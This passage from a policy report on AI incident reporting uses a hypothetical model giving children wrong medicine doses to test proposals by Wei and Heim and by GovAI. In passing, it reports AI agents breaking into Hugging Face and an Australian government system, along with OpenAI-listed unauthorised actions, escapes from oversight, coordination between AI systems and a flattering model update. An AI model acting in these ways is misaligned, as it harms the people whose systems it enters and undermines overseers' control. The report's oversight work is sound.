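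Even in the driving data, NHTSA found that companies had sometimes classed driver-assistance systems as fully automated, or the reverse, and it is working with them to correct the records. A regulator of shared models would do better to copy Cruise's agreement and apply it to one behaviour at a time. For example, the developer could report every 90 days how many questions about children's medicines it had sampled, how many replies gave an adult dose, and which version of the model wrote them.

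### Wei and Heim's seven choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and dams, and described seven dimensions of a reporting system's design. The right-hand column below shows their options applied to the dosing error, which is not one of their examples.

| Dimension | Options | For the dosing error |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Separate systems for flaws and for injuries |
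| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, their employees, governments | Deployers and users as well as the developer |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, with wide publication |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, harm | All four |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for the developer, voluntary for everyone else |
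| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential for the pharmacy, open about the model |
| What follows a report | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit, regulatory action | Warning all deployers, then an audit of the repair |

A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. Few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A pharmacy that feared blame for not checking its assistant's replies might never report the wrong doses. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system.

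On who should report, their closest parallel to a shared model is farm pesticides, which can harm people at many points between the factory and the dinner table. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, hospitals, most state governments and several federal agencies contribute information. Knowledge of a model's failures is similarly spread among developers, deployers and users.

How widely officials should share a report depends on the type of incident. Details of a security weakness can help attackers, but people can only learn from a safety hazard if they hear about it. Wei and Heim also note that engineers can often patch security weaknesses, while safety failures may be harder to fix in the model itself. A dosing error should therefore go to a safety channel that can keep the report open after the first fix.

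In a hospital study cited as evidence for collecting near misses, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If one wrong dose in 50 seriously injures a child, a rule that covers only serious injuries would leave out 98% of the evidence about the dosing flaw.

Mandatory reporting can produce far more information than voluntary reporting. Manufacturers with a legal duty to report file an estimated 90% of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database. Only 23 of 800 US railway companies joined a voluntary programme modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system. But companies exploit gaps in mandatory rules. When some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, companies there did not report thefts even if the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about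 data breaches. If an AI rule exempted wrong answers that came with a disclaimer, developers could avoid reporting by adding one to every answer.

Whether to offer anonymity depends on who is reporting and what they fear. A developer with a legal duty to report can hardly report anonymously, but its customers may need their names protected.

Much of the work begins after somebody files a report. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, and this makes the data hard to combine. Reports of a flaw in a shared model could be similarly hard to combine if pharmacies sent them to a health agency, banks sent them to a financial agency, and schools had nowhere to send them.

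Wei and Heim did not try to calculate whether the benefits of AI incident reporting would outweigh its costs. They doubt that aviation's voluntary reporting system would transfer easily to AI, because AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy think tank GovAI, proposes changes to the laws in US states and the European Union. Kara was responding mainly to the break-ins by AI agents, so his recommendations need testing against a behaviour that involves no break-in.

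1. **Require reports of near misses.** This would help if a near miss included a wrong dose that the father noticed in time. The rule would have to ask for one report per flaw with a count, not one per wrong dose.
2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** The dosing error came to light after release, so this would do little for it. It could help with an update like the flattering GPT-4o, if the rule covered testers' doubts as well as dramatic events. OpenAI has promised to publish cases from every stage of a model's life, even if they harmed nobody and were not part of a pattern, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026). The account lists unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems among the problems OpenAI will report, but it doesn't mention flattery.
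3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** The difficulty here is the word "serious". No single wrong dose that a parent catches would qualify, so the rule would need to consider the total across all deployers.
4. **Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions.** Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. A pharmacy's customer has a similar problem, because the website may not show which model wrote the reply. If attribution also meant labelling ordinary replies with the model and version, it would make matching far easier.
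5. **Specify what data developers must preserve.** This is probably the most useful of the seven for a diffuse behaviour, since nobody can calculate a rate after the developer has deleted the records. Keeping every conversation would be a serious risk to privacy, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes re-identify people in anonymised data. Daily counts for each version and a protected sample of conversations would serve the purpose with much less personal information.
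6. **Test safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.** A developer that found the dosing error itself would have more reason to report it. The protection would need conditions, such as a measured reduction in the behaviour.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, follow them up and share the lessons across the industry.** This comes closest to the last three stages of the path. But a developer can carry out its plan in full without changing how often the model gives the wrong dose, so the follow-up has to include a new count. Pharmacies would also need a direct warning, because a lesson shared among developers may never reach them.

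Kara's emphasis on investigation makes sense for events like the Hugging Face attack, which investigators could reconstruct from logs. For the dosing error, an investigator would mostly measure how often the error occurs, so the preserved data would matter more than the account of any one case.

### Too many reports and too few staff

A regulator that took this path could receive more reports than its staff could handle. The Frontier Model Forum warns that being able to receive reports doesn't mean being able to act on them, and that reporting requirements don't create the capacity to act. Companies might also spend their engineers' time on paperwork instead of repairs.

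If people report one wrong dose in 50, the dosing flaw brings in 73 reports a year. Suppose a regulator has 200 flaws of this size to deal with. It would receive 14,600 reports a year. At half an hour each, they would take about 7,300 hours to read, or the work of about four full-time employees, not counting the work of acting on them. A regulator could therefore afford to receive and triage the reports, and software could help by grouping similar ones.

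Investigating 200 flaws is harder, because each one needs a request for data, specialists who can tell whether the developer's answer is sound, and a later check on the repair. A team of ten might manage a few dozen a year, so it would have to leave most to the developers. The objection is strongest here, and an official without those specialists might accept a misleading count.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers a partial reply. Companies bear a reporting cost only when something goes wrong, and officials can ask for more documents in more serious cases and adjust the requirements as they learn. The report also cites evidence that incident reporting can prevent costly incidents and recalls. NHTSA has already adjusted its requirements, extending the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five in its 2025 order.

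For a shared model, the regulator could leave the counting to developers and audit a small sample of their counts. It could also start with flaws that several deployers had reported independently. Both would limit the work, but a flaw that only one small business had noticed would probably wait a long time.

### Who should receive the reports?

No existing body is well suited to all seven stages. The candidates differ mainly in whether they can compel a developer to act and whether people trust them enough to report.

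| Recipient | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency office, such as Cal OES | Passes urgent warnings to other authorities | No power under SB 53 to demand a repair |
| Standards body, such as NIST | Can design tests, and doesn't punish anyone | Can't compel a developer to hand over data |
| Security agency, such as the NSA or CISA | Used to handling secret methods of attack | Wrong doses and flattery fall outside its main work |
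| Regulator, such as the AI Office | Can demand data and impose fines | Companies may hold back for fear of a fine |
| Independent investigator, as in aviation | Can find causes and publish them | Suited to a few serious cases, and AI has no such body |

Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run mandatory systems, while agencies without the power to punish are generally better at encouraging candour. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. But allowing the public to report to regulators has improved product safety, especially when the regulator can act on the reports. For the dosing error, a standards body would be best at receiving the pharmacy's report and matching it with others. A regulator would be best at obtaining the developer's data and insisting on a warning. Flaws that attackers could exploit should also go to a security agency.

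This division means that reports have to be handed over partway, when they can get lost or promises of confidentiality can be broken. The standards body could reduce the risk to confidentiality by passing on only the model's version, the description of the flaw and the number of cases, without the names of the businesses that reported it. An independent investigator would become involved only after a death or a cluster of serious injuries.

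CSET proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, and emphasised sending reports to an independent outside organisation. Sending them all to one organisation would help with matching. But if that organisation could also impose fines, the pharmacy might hesitate to report for the reason Wei and Heim give.

The people harmed may also live in a country with no recipient for their reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined rules in four areas and found that they were most often missing for serious incident reporting. Only two of the United Kingdom's 44 relevant provisions covered incident reporting. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has called the lack of an incident reporting system a concerning gap in the UK's plans.

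Australia may soon have a regulator that could receive such reports. After OpenAI's agent entered a government system there, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider mandatory incident reports. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a new AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a story in The Guardian. If a pharmacy in Melbourne reported the dosing error to that regulator, the other pharmacies' conversations would still be on the developer's servers, probably in another country. Officials in both countries would need a shared case number, like the ones on NHTSA's crash reports, to know they were working on the same flaw.
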